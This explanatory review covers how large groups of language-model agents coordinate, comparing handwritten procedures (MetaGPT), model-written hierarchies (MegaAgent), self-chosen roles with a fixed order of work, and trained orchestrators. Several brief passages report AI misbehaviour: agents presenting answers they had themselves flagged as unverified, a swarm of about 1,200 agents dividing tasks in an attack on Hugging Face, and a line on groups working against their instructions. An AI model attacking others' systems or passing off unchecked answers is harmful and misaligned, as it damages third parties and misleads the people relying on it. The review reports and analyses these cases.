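# Coordinating Hundreds of Language-Model Agents Without Written Procedures

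## What it means for agents to coordinate without a written procedure

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model only reads and writes text; the tools let it search the web, open files, run code or send messages. On each turn, the model reads its instructions and the record of its work so far, writes out some reasoning and calls a tool. The software around the model adds the result to the record, and the next turn begins. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) as models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

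Developers now put many agents on one task. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes an experiment at Cursor, a maker of programming tools, in which hundreds of agents worked at once on a single project and wrote over a million lines of code. Journalists often call such a group a "swarm", which CBS News defines in *What is an "AI swarm"* as AIs "that work together to accomplish a shared goal".

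A team of hundreds of people would normally work from a written plan for who does what, in what order, and what each person passes on. Agents can follow such a plan too, and several early systems relied on one. This reference covers groups of hundreds or thousands of agents that have no such plan. Researchers disagree about what produces coordination in these groups.

### Why one agent runs out of room and time

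A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called the context window and is measured in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In Anthropic's research system, the window held 200,000 tokens and the software cut off anything beyond that, so the lead agent first saved its plan to a separate memory. Large tasks generate far more text than that. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on a set of software-repair tasks. That is about 52,000 tokens a turn, so the total probably counts the same text again each time the model rereads it.

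In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four open models hard search questions. As the record of a search grew, the agents increasingly gave up or offered a wrong answer that they had described as unverified in their own reasoning, even with much of the context window still free. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's attempts ended in one of these two ways. Prompting the agent to keep searching reduced the share only to 57.8%. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports a related pattern in coding agents, which reread files they have already processed and repeat tool calls that have already failed.

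Researchers disagree about whether the length of the record is to blame. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, blames the number of steps. If a task consists of *H* steps that depend on one another, and each succeeds with probability *r*, the whole task succeeds with probability *r* to the power *H*, so at *r* = 0.99 a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. In one of Mittal's tests, an agent had to follow a chain of links, each of which revealed only the next. Seven of nine models succeeded every time with two links, but none succeeded in more than a third of its attempts with sixteen. On other tasks, results got worse when Mittal shortened the agent's record. The tasks were synthetic and the models were small or old (including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku), so these rates are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

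On both explanations, dividing the work should help, because each agent then has a shorter record and a shorter sequence of steps. But this holds only where the parts do not depend on each other. Adding agents would not help with Mittal's hidden chain, because no agent can look up the ninth link until the eighth has been found.

The other constraint is time, because an agent that takes one step after another needs time in proportion to the number of steps, as *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot AI's Kimi Team, points out. In one of Anthropic's tests, for example, a single agent searched company by company for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500 and failed to find the answer. A group of agents that divided the companies among themselves found it.

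The agent that divided the work is an orchestrator, which splits a task, starts other agents (its sub-agents) and collects their results. According to Anthropic, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a group uses about 15 times as many. How well this arrangement works depends on how well the orchestrator delegates. Xia and colleagues compared seven ways of keeping an agent's record short, including handing parts of the work to sub-agents that return only a summary. With the model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, this method raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 35.0% to 54.0%, the best result of the seven. With GLM-4.7, it came last of the seven on average across three sets of questions, though it still beat an agent that kept its whole record.

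### A procedure that people wrote: MetaGPT

A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a list of roles, steps and hand-overs that people decide on before the agents start. The best-known early example comes from *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), which simulates a software company with five roles. The roles work in sequence, and each must deliver a document or piece of code in a set format.

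| Role | Works from | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | The user's request | A requirements document: goals, user stories, competing products, a list of requirements |
| Architect | The requirements document | A system design: files, data structures, interfaces, the order in which parts call each other |
| Project manager | The system design | A task list, with a task for each code file |
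| Engineer | The task, the design and the requirements | Code, after running it and correcting errors in up to three further attempts |
| Tester | The code | Unit tests, which are small programs that each check one function, and corrections |

Hong and colleagues used set formats so that each role would receive everything it needed in a form it could use. They compare free conversation between agents to the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it is passed along. To test whether the roles mattered, they removed some and reran two programming tasks. With only the engineer, the software scored 1.0 on a scale from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless), and people had to correct it ten times. With a product manager, architect and project manager added, it scored 4.0 and needed 2.5 corrections on average. Two tasks are thin evidence, and the system ran on models from 2023.

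In the worked example in the paper's appendix, the user asks for a drawing program, but the requirements document and the design describe a colour meter, a tool that reads the colour of a point on the screen. The code and tests are for a colour picker. The appendix may combine documents from two different runs. If it doesn't, every role did its job on the wrong product. A procedure of this kind allows that error because each role checks its work against the document it received.

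MetaGPT also has a coordination protocol, which sets who may say what to whom and when, whereas its procedure sets what work gets done. Hong and colleagues describe the two separately. Under the protocol, agents post their documents to a shared pool of messages. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of message its role needs and starts work only when everything it depends on has arrived. A developer could keep the pool without the five roles, or keep the roles and have the agents talk in pairs. The survey *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four such communication structures: layers, direct contact between peers, a central agent that relays messages, and the shared pool.

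A group without a written procedure can still have strict rules. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) found that the best system was one in which agents act in a fixed order and each chooses its own role, under a protocol written by a person but with no written procedure.

### Why people cannot write one for 500 agents

MetaGPT needed five role descriptions and a handful of document formats, which a small team can write and test. *MegaAgent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), whose system ran about 590 agents on one task, argues that this approach does not carry over to large groups, because the human effort of specifying roles, steps and lines of communication becomes the bottleneck. A rough count supports this argument, since 500 agents form 124,750 possible pairs. Most pairs never need to communicate, but whoever writes the procedure has to know which ones do.

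The argument about effort applies only when agents do different things and depend on each other's results. If 500 agents each translate one page of a manual, a single instruction covers them all.

For such work, people also cannot write down all the steps in advance, however much effort they put in, because they don't know them yet. Anthropic's engineers make this point about research, where what an agent finds in one search determines what it should search for next. Hong and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in an appendix, noting that in a real software company the procedure may change as the work goes on. Lin writes that the Cursor team's first instinct, too, was that planning ahead would be too rigid. The team later set the kinds of role but let the agents supply the tasks. Willison (2026) summarises this arrangement in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a short note on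 Lin's post: planners and sub-planners create tasks, workers carry them out, and at the end of each cycle another agent judges whether the project is complete.

### Four sources of coordination

Coordination can come from people who write a procedure beforehand, from a model that writes one at the start of the task, from the agents working it out during the task, or from training that has built coordinating behaviour into the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does). To see how these differ, suppose that 12 agents have to find the security flaws in an online shop's code, which has about 240 files, and report each flaw once.

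When people write the procedure, an engineer who knows the shop plans the work the day before. Eight agents will read 30 files each, folder by folder. Two will try to reproduce every flaw the readers report, one will remove duplicates, and one will write the final report. Anyone can inspect this plan, and if a folder goes unread, it is clear which agent failed. But agents following it can miss a flaw that arises only from the way the payment code uses the login code. If the two are in folders assigned to different agents, no agent reads both or has a reason to under the plan.

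If a model writes the procedure, the person types a single sentence. One of the 12 agents acts as orchestrator, looks through the folders, notices that the payment code calls the login code, and gives both to the same three agents. It then writes instructions for the other 11. MegaAgent works this way. The plan now fits the code at hand, but a mistake or vague wording by the orchestrator can spoil all 11 sets of instructions. When Anthropic's orchestrator delegated with phrases as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

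In self-organisation, nobody assigns the agents roles; they choose their own and divide the labour as they work. In the shop, they might share a message board with two rules that a person wrote: claim a file before reading it, and release it afterwards. One agent claims the login code and posts that user sessions never expire. Two others then release the page layout files they had claimed and turn to the payment code that relies on those sessions. The group can react within minutes to what it finds, but every agent uses turns to read the board, and the page layout may go unread because no agent has a duty to return to it. Agents have also divided work in this way when nobody wanted them to. In the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents shared out the tasks, according to CBS News.

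With training, the orchestrator learns how to divide work before it sees the shop's code. Developers run it through many other tasks and apply reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earned a high score more likely. When it reviews the shop's code, it splits the work in the way that scored well before, without being told to in its prompt. It perhaps makes seven parts, where an untrained orchestrator would have used all 11 helpers. The Kimi Team trained the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5 this way and left the sub-agents' weights unchanged. Kimi's release page advertises up to 100 sub-agents "without predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows". A person can still read the instructions that such an orchestrator sends out, but the habits that produced them are in its weights and can't be read the way the engineer's plan could.

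Actual systems mix these sources. Anthropic's orchestrator writes the division of work itself, but early versions started as many as 50 sub-agents for simple queries. The engineers responded by adding rules of thumb to its prompt, which call for one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. A trained orchestrator also has to write a plan for each new task. The four labels refer to the main source of the division of work, and most systems with hundreds of agents contain some rules that people wrote.

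### Agents with one goal and agents that serve different people

All 12 agents in the example work for the shop, and any disagreements between them are easy to settle. If two of them claim the payment code at the same moment, any tie-break will do, such as giving it to the agent with the lower number, because the shop loses nothing either way. If they dispute whether a flaw is real, one of them can run the code to check. The survey by Guo and colleagues classifies such groups under cooperation. It lists debate, in which agents attack each other's answers to arrive at a better one, as a separate category.

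Now suppose the shop is for sale, and six of the agents work for the buyer and six for the seller. Whether a flaw counts as severe affects the price. The seller's agents gain by keeping quiet about known weaknesses, and the buyer's agents gain by exaggerating them. A tie-break that would have been harmless before now costs one side money. These agents have to bargain, exchanging offers and objections until both sides accept a result or walk away. More computing power or a better plan would not remove the conflict, because it is between the people the agents serve.

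Bargaining methods can also be useful to agents that share a single goal. In Contract Net, a scheme from 1980, agents bid for tasks that another agent announces, and the bids show which agent is best placed to do the work. Hong and colleagues mention a marketplace in which agents list services at a price and other agents buy them. Such a market is optional for a group with one goal, because an orchestrator could hand out the tasks instead. When buyer and seller have different goals, an orchestrator has no authority to do that unless both agree to grant it.

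Researchers take four views on what should replace the handwritten procedure for large groups of agents doing varied work. Some would have a model write the procedure when the task arrives. Dochkina would fix only the order in which the agents work and let them choose their roles. The Kimi Team and others would train models to coordinate. Others would have people set the rules of negotiation and let the agents decide what to agree on, which particularly suits agents with different owners. The choice among these approaches depends on several questions of fact: whether results keep improving as a group grows from ten agents to hundreds; whether training that makes agents good partners under a common goal has the same effect when their interests differ; whether agreement among hundreds of agents is a reason to trust an answer more, given that they may all run on the same model; what such a group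 does once it starts to work against its instructions; and whether people can supervise agents that exchange tens of thousands of messages.

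## Letting a model write the procedure: MegaAgent

If people can't write a procedure for hundreds of agents, a model could write one when the task arrives. Wang and colleagues built MegaAgent to do this. They object that handwritten procedures take effort and tie a system to one kind of work. For example, MetaGPT gives its agents the roles of a software company, and when the researchers asked it for national policies, it wrote a Python program for managing policies. They also point out that most earlier systems run their agents one after another, so every added agent makes the task take longer.

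### From one prompt to a hierarchy

A person starts MegaAgent by giving a prompt to a single agent, the Boss Agent. In the first test, the task was to program Gobang, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and the first to get five in a row wins. The prompt cast the Boss as Bob, the leader of a software club, and asked it to recruit employees by writing each one a prompt with the employee's name, job, tasks and collaborators. Wang and colleagues included a sample prompt from an unrelated project, writing a novel, and warned the Boss that every employee is lazy and ignores anything its prompt doesn't mention.

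The Boss replied with a procedure much like one a person would write. In one run, Bob lists the game's features in a file and Alice turns the list into a design. Carol programs the computer opponent from that design while David programs the rules, and Eve joins the two parts into a working program. The software then starts an agent with each of these prompts.

In larger tasks, the Boss recruits admin agents, each responsible for one part of the task. An admin can do its part alone or recruit a group, adding each agent by calling a function with the agent's name, a description and a starting prompt. A recruit that finds its own part too large can become an admin and recruit agents below it, so the number of levels is not fixed in advance.

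### Messages, shared files and checks

An agent can message only its direct superior, its direct subordinates and the members of its own group. Agents in different groups therefore communicate through their admins, who form their own group under the Boss. This rule keeps the number of contacts per agent small even when the system is large.

Each agent has a queue of incoming messages and is idle while the queue is empty. When a message arrives, the agent processes it and sends a response. An agent can message several others at once, and they then work in parallel. To keep each agent's record short, the software shows it only the latest messages (six in the Gobang test, ten in a later one) and the older message closest in meaning to the newest, retrieved from a database of everything the agent has sent and received.

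Working at the same time creates a problem with shared files. Suppose Carol reads the design file and spends a minute rewriting it, and David saves a correction to the same file in the meantime. If Carol's version simply replaced the file, David's correction would disappear. MegaAgent avoids this with Git, a program that software developers use to keep track of versions:

1. When an agent reads a file, it also receives a commit hash, a code that identifies the version it has read.
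2. When it writes to the file, it has to supply that hash, so the software knows which version the change was based on.
3. The software merges the change into the newest version.
4. If the two versions conflict, it asks the agent to resolve the conflict.

A global lock allows only one Git operation at a time, so two agents can't merge their changes simultaneously.

The system checks the work at three levels. Each agent keeps a checklist of its tasks. When a group has finished, its admin compares the checklists with the results and can send work back. Above the groups, an OS Agent (named after a computer's operating system) checks that output has the right format. When no agent has anything left to do, the OS Agent reads all the files and decides whether to continue or stop. An agent whose output fails a check receives an error message and tries again, up to thirty times in a round. Wang and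 colleagues also treat an agent's refusal to do its task as a fault to work around. They acknowledge that the checklists, which a model writes, may be wrong.

### Seven agents program a board game

Wang and colleagues ran the Gobang test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. MegaAgent used seven agents and produced a working game on the first attempt, in 800 seconds and for $6.90. The player and the computer could both make moves, and the game ended when one side had five in a row. The researchers call the computer opponent naive, although the prompt had asked for a very strong one.

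They gave the same task to four other systems, three times each, using GPT-4o or, where a system didn't support it, the older GPT-4. None of them produced a complete game:

- **AutoGen**, which ran with two agents in conversation, once wrote a program that ended with a comment promising more to come. In another attempt, its computer opponent examined so many possible moves that it would never have made one.
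- **MetaGPT** produced code that crashed, an opponent stuck in an infinite loop, or a different game, such as tic-tac-toe.
- **CAMEL**, in which one agent plays a user who instructs another, left out a file that the rest of its program needed.
- **AgentVerse** has agents draft a solution and then score it. It rejected its own work for ten rounds in two attempts, and in the third it accepted a program with parts still missing. Each attempt cost about $8.07, more than MegaAgent's success.

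Wang and colleagues classify AgentVerse as a system without a predefined procedure, so its failure suggests that letting a model decide how to organise the work isn't enough. MegaAgent's agents could also run their code and read the error messages. Wang and colleagues suspect that MetaGPT failed because it couldn't do this. In Hong and colleagues' description of MetaGPT, however, the engineer agent does run its code, so the setup in this test may have left that step out. Some of MegaAgent's advantage may therefore come from its tools.

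A more direct test of the idea would compare the Boss's procedure with one that a person wrote for the same game. Wang and colleagues wrote one for six agents and describe it as a benchmark, but they report no result for it.

The MegaAgent paper also tests the system with parts removed. When the agents had to work one after another, writing the game took 4,505 seconds, 5.6 times as long as with the full system. Without monitoring, the finished game didn't end when a player got five in a row, and no agent noticed. When admins couldn't recruit other agents, the program went into an infinite loop, and the admin responsible for the computer opponent could neither fix it nor get help.

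The recruitment result is doubtful. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues write that they had switched recruitment off in the Gobang experiment "for efficiency", and the game worked. Both versions report seven agents, 800 seconds and $6.90 for the successful run. If the earlier description is correct, the system could write the game without recruiting anyone below the first level, and the later failure was probably due to chance differences between runs.

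### 590 agents write national policies

Only the second test used hundreds of agents. The Boss played the leader of a nation and had to recruit ministers and produce a detailed policy for every department. Each minister drafted a policy, recruited agents to play citizens, asked them for comments and revised the draft. MegaAgent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model than the other systems used, and the run cost $3.30.

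Wang and colleagues used five language models to judge whether each document was reasonable as a national policy. The models were Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview.

| System | Agents | Time | Tokens | Output | Policies judged reasonable (average of five judges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 1 | 40 s | 3,550 | An outline | 0 of 5 |
| MetaGPT | 6 | 580 s | 64,776 | A Python program | No judgement reported |
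| CAMEL | 2 | 1,380 s | 73,142 | Plans for carrying out policies | 3.0 of 12 |
| AgentVerse | 4 | 510 s | 55,876 | Drafts that it rejected itself | 2.2 of 13 |
| MegaAgent | 590 | 2,991 s | 8,845,042 | Complete policies | 27.4 of 31 |

MegaAgent used about 120 times as many tokens as CAMEL, the next largest user, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having many agents from the effect of using far more tokens. AutoGen's single agent stopped after 40 seconds, and no single agent had a comparable number of tokens to draft the policies one by one, criticise each and revise it. About 96% of MegaAgent's tokens were text that its agents read, and the rest were text they wrote.

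Wang and colleagues came closest to testing a smaller group in a run where ministers couldn't recruit other agents. The ministers' policies were short and imprecise, and some topics were missing. But these ministers had lost their reviewers as well as their helpers, and the researchers didn't give them extra rounds of revision to compensate. They also didn't run MegaAgent with different numbers of agents, such as 50 and 200, to see whether the policies improved. Qian et al. (2025), in *Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, varied the number of agents in another system and report gains that follow a logistic curve, which eventually flattens.

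The task also may not have needed 590 agents. The earlier version of the paper describes nine ministers, and a handwritten prompt told each to test its draft on no more than five citizens, which makes at most 55 agents including the leader. Either the ministers recruited new citizens for many rounds of testing, or they exceeded the limit. Most of the 590 agents played citizens who commented on drafts, and one general instruction could cover that job, so the test did not require hundreds of different instructions.

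The Boss did have to write connected instructions for the nine ministers, and in the run the earlier version describes, it made mistakes that a careful person would have caught. It told each minister to follow the guidelines in the same file that minister was supposed to write. It told the education minister to work with a minister of workforce development, whom it never recruited. It also had six ministers pass their finished documents in a circle, from education to finance, economy, innovation, technology and environment, and back to education.

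The group still produced its policies. The ministers may have sorted out the errors in conversation, or the errors may have done no harm because a health policy and a trade policy can be written almost independently. In the second case, the task was a weak test of coordination, because the result would look much the same without any.

### What the judges could tell apart

Wang and colleagues checked their judges on 100 texts. Half were real policies on health, tax, technology and the environment from the American and British governments and the World Health Organization. The other half were conversations and meeting summaries. On average, the judges classified 89% of the texts correctly.

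A judge can pass this check just by recognising that a text looks like a policy. To test whether it can tell good policies from bad ones, the researchers would have needed to include bad ones, such as policies with contradictory rules or impossible budgets. The judges did reject most of the other systems' output, but AutoGen had written outlines and CAMEL had written plans, so a judge could reject both for being the wrong kind of text.

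The health policy in the paper's appendix illustrates the difference. Wang and colleagues present it as a final version, and it reads like a policy, but an official couldn't apply it. It requires a health assessment for every urban project above a certain budget, with the amount "to be defined". The earlier version gives a longer text, in which a later section is an instruction to define that amount and others ask for proposed funding sources and ways to measure safety. These passages look like comments from the citizen agents that a minister copied into the policy without acting on them.

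MegaAgent's results are more mixed on tasks with checkable answers. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, MegaAgent scored 69.0 and AutoGen 69.5. TravelPlanner is a set of 180 trips to plan within a budget and other constraints. In a version that supplies all the information needed, MegaAgent's plans met every constraint for 10.0% of the trips. The best result from a single model was 4.4%, by GPT-4-Turbo when asked directly.

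That comparison comes closer to showing what a group adds, and it favours the group. But the difference is ten trips out of 180, and GPT-4-Turbo satisfied more of the users' individual requirements (47.1% against 40.5%). GPT-4-Turbo is also a 2023 model, so a newer model behind MegaAgent could explain part of the gap.

All of these results come from models from 2024 or earlier. Those models struggled to write a simple board game, a far smaller program than the one the Cursor team's agents later wrote. Better models would probably make fewer mistakes when writing instructions for others. They would also get further alone, so a new test might or might not favor large groups.

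### How running time grows with the group

Wang and colleagues claim that MegaAgent's communication time grows with the logarithm of the number of agents, or O(log *n*). In systems that run agents one after another, it grows in proportion to the number of agents, or O(*n*), so twice as many agents take twice as long.

The argument depends on the shape of the hierarchy. If every admin has *k* subordinates, the first level below the Boss has *k* agents, the second has *k*², and the *d*-th has *k*ᵈ, so *n* agents need roughly log *n* / log *k* levels. With eight subordinates per admin, three levels below the Boss hold 8 + 64 + 512 = 584 agents, very close to the size of the policy group. If all agents on a level work at the same time, a message from the Boss reaches everyone in three steps. Multiplying the group by eight would add only one step.

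This requires a balanced tree, in which admins have similar numbers of subordinates and the number per admin stays fixed as the group grows. The policy group was not organized this way. Its nine ministers had about 580 agents below them, or some 64 each on average. Doubling the number of citizens under the same nine ministers would add no levels to the tree, but each minister would have twice as many comments to read. Since ministers read their messages themselves, their working time would grow roughly in proportion to the group. The logarithm also applies only to time, and the number of tokens, and therefore the cost, still rises with every agent that does any work.

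As evidence for the claim, Wang and colleagues note that MegaAgent's 590 agents finished in 2,991 seconds, while CAMEL took 1,380 seconds with two. That is about 5 seconds per agent for MegaAgent and 690 for CAMEL. But adding agents that work in parallel lowers the time per agent even if they contribute nothing. If the ministers had recruited another 590 citizens and given them no work, the figure would have dropped to about 2.5 seconds. The two systems also ran on different models and produced different things, so the comparison can't show how MegaAgent's time changes as it adds agents.

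The benefit of working in parallel has better support. When Wang and colleagues made the policy agents take turns, the system had recruited just over 100 of them after four hours, and most were still planning. The researchers stopped the run. The admins had also recruited fewer subordinates and written simpler policies. Taking turns was therefore impractical for this task, though the run involved a different, smaller group of agents.

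### What people still design

Wang and colleagues present MegaAgent as a system without predefined procedures. It does write the roles and hand-overs for each new task, but people designed much of the organisation around them. They put a boss above the admins and set the rules for who may message whom, the message format, and when an agent must retry. They also designed the checklists and the reviews by admins and the OS Agent.

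The prompts for the policy test contain much of the procedure too. A person wrote that the leader should recruit ministers and that each minister should draft a policy, test it on citizens and then revise it. The model added the list of departments, the wording of each role, the choice of collaborators and the policies themselves. This saves most of the writing, since one page of instructions led to a group of 590 agents. But someone who wanted a different kind of result would need to work out a suitable sequence of steps and put it in the prompt, much like someone writing a standard operating procedure.

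MegaAgent also learns nothing from one task to the next. The model's weights stay the same, and the Boss begins every task without a record of which earlier plans succeeded. If the Boss sends documents round in a circle during one task, nothing in the system makes it less likely to do so again. An engineer could read the logs and correct the prompt, but a person would then be improving the procedure by hand again.

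*All It Takes Is One Prompt* (Wang et al., 2025), a workshop version of the work, and the version published in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2025 give the same figures of 800 seconds and 590 agents. Both report results from the same set of experiments. The earlier version describes the policy figures as the result of a single test whose outcome may vary.

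## Leaving roles to the agents and fixing only the order of work

MegaAgent's Boss writes all the agents' instructions before work begins, so it has to guess what the task will need. Dochkina proposes that no agent should write these instructions. She recommends that a person fix the order in which the agents take turns. Each agent then reads what the earlier ones have produced, chooses its own role, and adds its part or decides to add nothing.

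She tested this in early 2026 with eight language models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. She reports more than 25,000 runs, although her breakdown of the experiments adds up to 20,810. Many of those runs addressed other questions, such as how groups cope when some agents disappear. The comparison behind her main claim used groups of 8 and 16 agents.

### Four protocols

The four protocols she compares differ mainly in what an agent knows at the moment it commits to a role.

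| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What the chooser has seen | Model calls for *N* agents | Steps that have to follow one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for everybody | The task | *N* + 1 | 2 |
| Sequential | Each agent, in turn | The task and the finished work of all earlier agents | *N* | *N* |
| Broadcast | Each agent, all at once | The task and the role every other agent intends to take | 2*N* | 2 |
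| Shared | Each agent, all at once | The task and the roles agents took in previous tasks | *N* | 1 |

With 16 agents, Sequential and Shared both need 16 model calls, Coordinator needs 17, and Broadcast needs 32. If each call takes 20 seconds, Shared finishes in 20 seconds, Coordinator and Broadcast in 40 seconds, and Sequential in more than five minutes.

One of Dochkina's examples of a difficult task is planning a company's move to "zero trust", a security approach in which the network checks the identity behind every request. Suppose eight agents receive this task.

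Under Coordinator, one agent reads the task and hands out roles. It has one agent list the company's systems, another design the new logins, a third draw up the schedule, and so on. These agents all write at the same time, so the one drawing up the schedule has to decide when each system will move without having seen the list of systems. If the coordinator forgot the suppliers who log in from outside, no agent covers them.

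Under Sequential, the first agent decides to list the systems and notes that the old payroll server can't handle the new logins. The second reads this and takes on the job of replacing the server. Later agents add the supplier logins, the budget and a schedule that allows for the payroll problem. The eighth reads all of it, finds nothing missing and abstains.

Under Broadcast, all eight agents first announce what they intend to do, and three of them say they will design the logins. Everyone sees the clash, but they all make their final choice at the same moment, so the three may all switch to the budget and leave nobody designing the logins.

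In Shared, each agent looks up who did what in earlier tasks and starts writing, without even seeing the announcements. If the records show that nobody has covered budgets lately, several agents may decide to cover them.

### What the comparison found

An LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of other models, scored each result from one to four on accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. Dochkina adds up the four grades and divides by 16, so scores range from 0.25 to 1. The pilot used both multi-phase tasks, like the one above, and harder tasks in which the people involved have conflicting interests. The later tests in the table used only the multi-phase tasks.

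| Group | Coordinator | Sequential | Broadcast | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.640 | 0.724 | 0.510 | 0.503 |
| 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.767 | 0.875 | – | – |
| 16 agents, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.738 | 0.829 | – | – |
| 16 agents, GLM-5 | 0.713 | 0.800 | – | – |

Sequential scored 44% higher than Shared in the pilot, a lead of about 3.5 points out of 16. It led Coordinator by 1.3 points in the pilot and by 1.4 to 1.7 points in the later tests. Sequential beat Coordinator with four models from four developers, which is good evidence that this lead isn't specific to one model.

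The evidence against Broadcast and Shared is weaker, because their scores come only from the pilot, which used GPT-4.1-mini. That is a small model, and Dochkina argues that agents need a strong model to organise themselves well. She attributes 44% of the variation in quality among strong models to the protocol, but that figure is the gap between two GPT-4.1-mini scores.

The table also doesn't show how Sequential compares with Coordinator on the hardest tasks. With 16 agents and Sequential, Claude's score dropped from 0.875 to 0.594 when interests conflicted, but she gives no Coordinator score for those tasks.

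Some of Sequential's extra quality may also have come from extra computation. Its DeepSeek runs used about 47,000 tokens each. For Coordinator, she reports only a ratio of quality to tokens, which implies about 28,000 tokens per run if it refers to the same tasks.

### Is it the free roles or the finished work?

Dochkina attributes Sequential's lead to agents seeing finished work, which shows what the group already has. By contrast, an intention may change before the work begins, a record of earlier tasks may not apply to the current one, and a coordinator's plan is limited by one agent's judgement. She compares Sequential to a sports draft, in which each team knows every earlier pick and so tends to fill the gaps in its own squad.

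The explanation is plausible, and it implies that the order of work helped more than the freedom to choose roles. In the pilot, Broadcast and Shared also let agents choose their roles, but without finished work to build on, and both scored well below Coordinator, which assigned roles centrally. A direct test would keep the fixed order but assign the roles beforehand, much as MetaGPT does, but she reports no such run.

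*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) comes closer to isolating the order of work. Teams of agents wrote market reports about 43 laptops. People assigned the roles, and in every team a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a critic worked in that order. Each could read everything written so far. In half of the 86 runs, a manager agent could comment but not reject anything, and in the other half it could send work back up to twice.

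The teams whose manager could not reject work wrote slightly better reports. Five LLM judges gave their reports 4.72 out of 5 for usefulness, against 4.62 for the other teams, which also used 51.5% more tokens. Agachan and colleagues traced the difference in quality to the revisions. First drafts were about equally good in both kinds of team, but when a manager demanded changes, the writer kept most of the text and added hedges such as "may" and "could". Final reports from these teams contained 53% more hedges.

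This supports fixing the order of work without a boss who can overrule the workers, but not letting agents choose their roles, since none of the agents in these teams did. Agachan and colleagues also conclude that a manager is worth having when it can verify the work. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because both kinds of team made almost no errors on the part of the task they could check, the laptops' specifications.

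### Invented roles and agents that sit out

Agents that choose their own roles rarely keep the same one. In ten tasks with 16 agents running on Claude, Dochkina counted 115 different roles. Across a larger set of runs, groups of eight used 5,006 different role names. In groups of 64, 54% of the names occurred only once. She concludes that developers who assign fixed roles impose a human limitation on agents, because people, unlike models, need retraining to change jobs.

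But a count of names can exaggerate the variety. "Cloud security architect" and "security architect for cloud systems" could be counted as two roles, and she doesn't mention merging such pairs. Groups of 64 agents used 5,010 names, just four more than groups of eight. If larger groups were really dividing the work more finely, the difference would probably be bigger.

Abstention may be more useful, because a group that can shrink itself doesn't need a person to guess the right size. In one experiment, 60 agents contributed nothing under both Coordinator and Sequential. The coordinator had excluded all 60 in its runs, while 38 of the 60 under Sequential had chosen to withdraw. In groups of 256, about 45% of the agents sat out.

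That still leaves about 140 agents working. The tasks in those runs had three to five steps, so abstention removed far fewer agents than it could have. An abstaining agent also uses compute, because under Sequential it has to read the work so far before it can judge that it has nothing to add.

### The capability threshold and the case of GLM-5

Dochkina limits her recommendation to strong models. She compared groups of eight that chose their roles freely with groups whose roles were fixed in advance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, free roles scored 0.594 and fixed roles 0.574, a gain of 3.5%. With GLM-5, free roles scored 0.519 and fixed roles again 0.574, a loss of 9.6%. She infers that agents below some threshold of capability do better with a rigid structure.

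This result is compatible with the earlier table, where GLM-5 gained 12.2% from Sequential, because that gain is relative to Coordinator, which doesn't use fixed roles. Under Coordinator, a GLM-5 agent invents the roles for each task. If GLM-5 is bad at choosing roles, it will probably be bad at choosing them for 15 other agents too, so it can do worse with free roles than with fixed ones and still do better under Sequential than under Coordinator. The two comparisons also used different group sizes, and she labels the free groups in the smaller one "freeform" without saying how that relates to the four protocols.

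If this reading is right, a developer can learn little about Sequential from the threshold. It would be more useful to compare Sequential with roles written by a person, on the same model and tasks, but she doesn't report that comparison for any model. Her advice against assigning roles in advance therefore rests mostly on the 3.5% gain with one model, Claude. That gain is a third of a point out of 16, and she reports no significance test for it.

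Two models are also too few to locate a threshold, and her account of what happens below it is inconsistent. She takes Claude's higher abstention rate (8.6%, against 0.8% for GLM-5) as a sign that it can assess its own competence, but elsewhere she writes that models below the threshold abstain too much.

### What the runs with 256 agents tested

Dochkina reports that quality holds steady as groups grow. With GPT-4.1-mini, groups of 64 scored 0.964 and groups of 256 scored 0.967, and the differences between the four sizes she tried were not statistically significant. These runs used her easiest tasks, such as a security review of a single programming interface. A score of 0.964 is more than 15 points out of 16, which leaves almost no room for a larger group to improve. The runs therefore show only that adding agents did not reduce quality on easy tasks. She advises developers to spend money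 on better models before more agents.

Quality also held steady without self-organisation. In an earlier series with fixed roles, her groups scored between 0.949 and 0.955 at every size from 8 to 64 agents.

It is also doubtful that the largest groups used Sequential. She doesn't name the protocol for these runs, but she reports that they took 10.9 minutes with 64 agents and 13.0 minutes with 256. Under Sequential, 256 agents would need four times as many calls in a row, so their runs should have taken over 40 minutes if each call took as long as it did with 64. The actual increase of 19% fits a protocol in which agents work in parallel.

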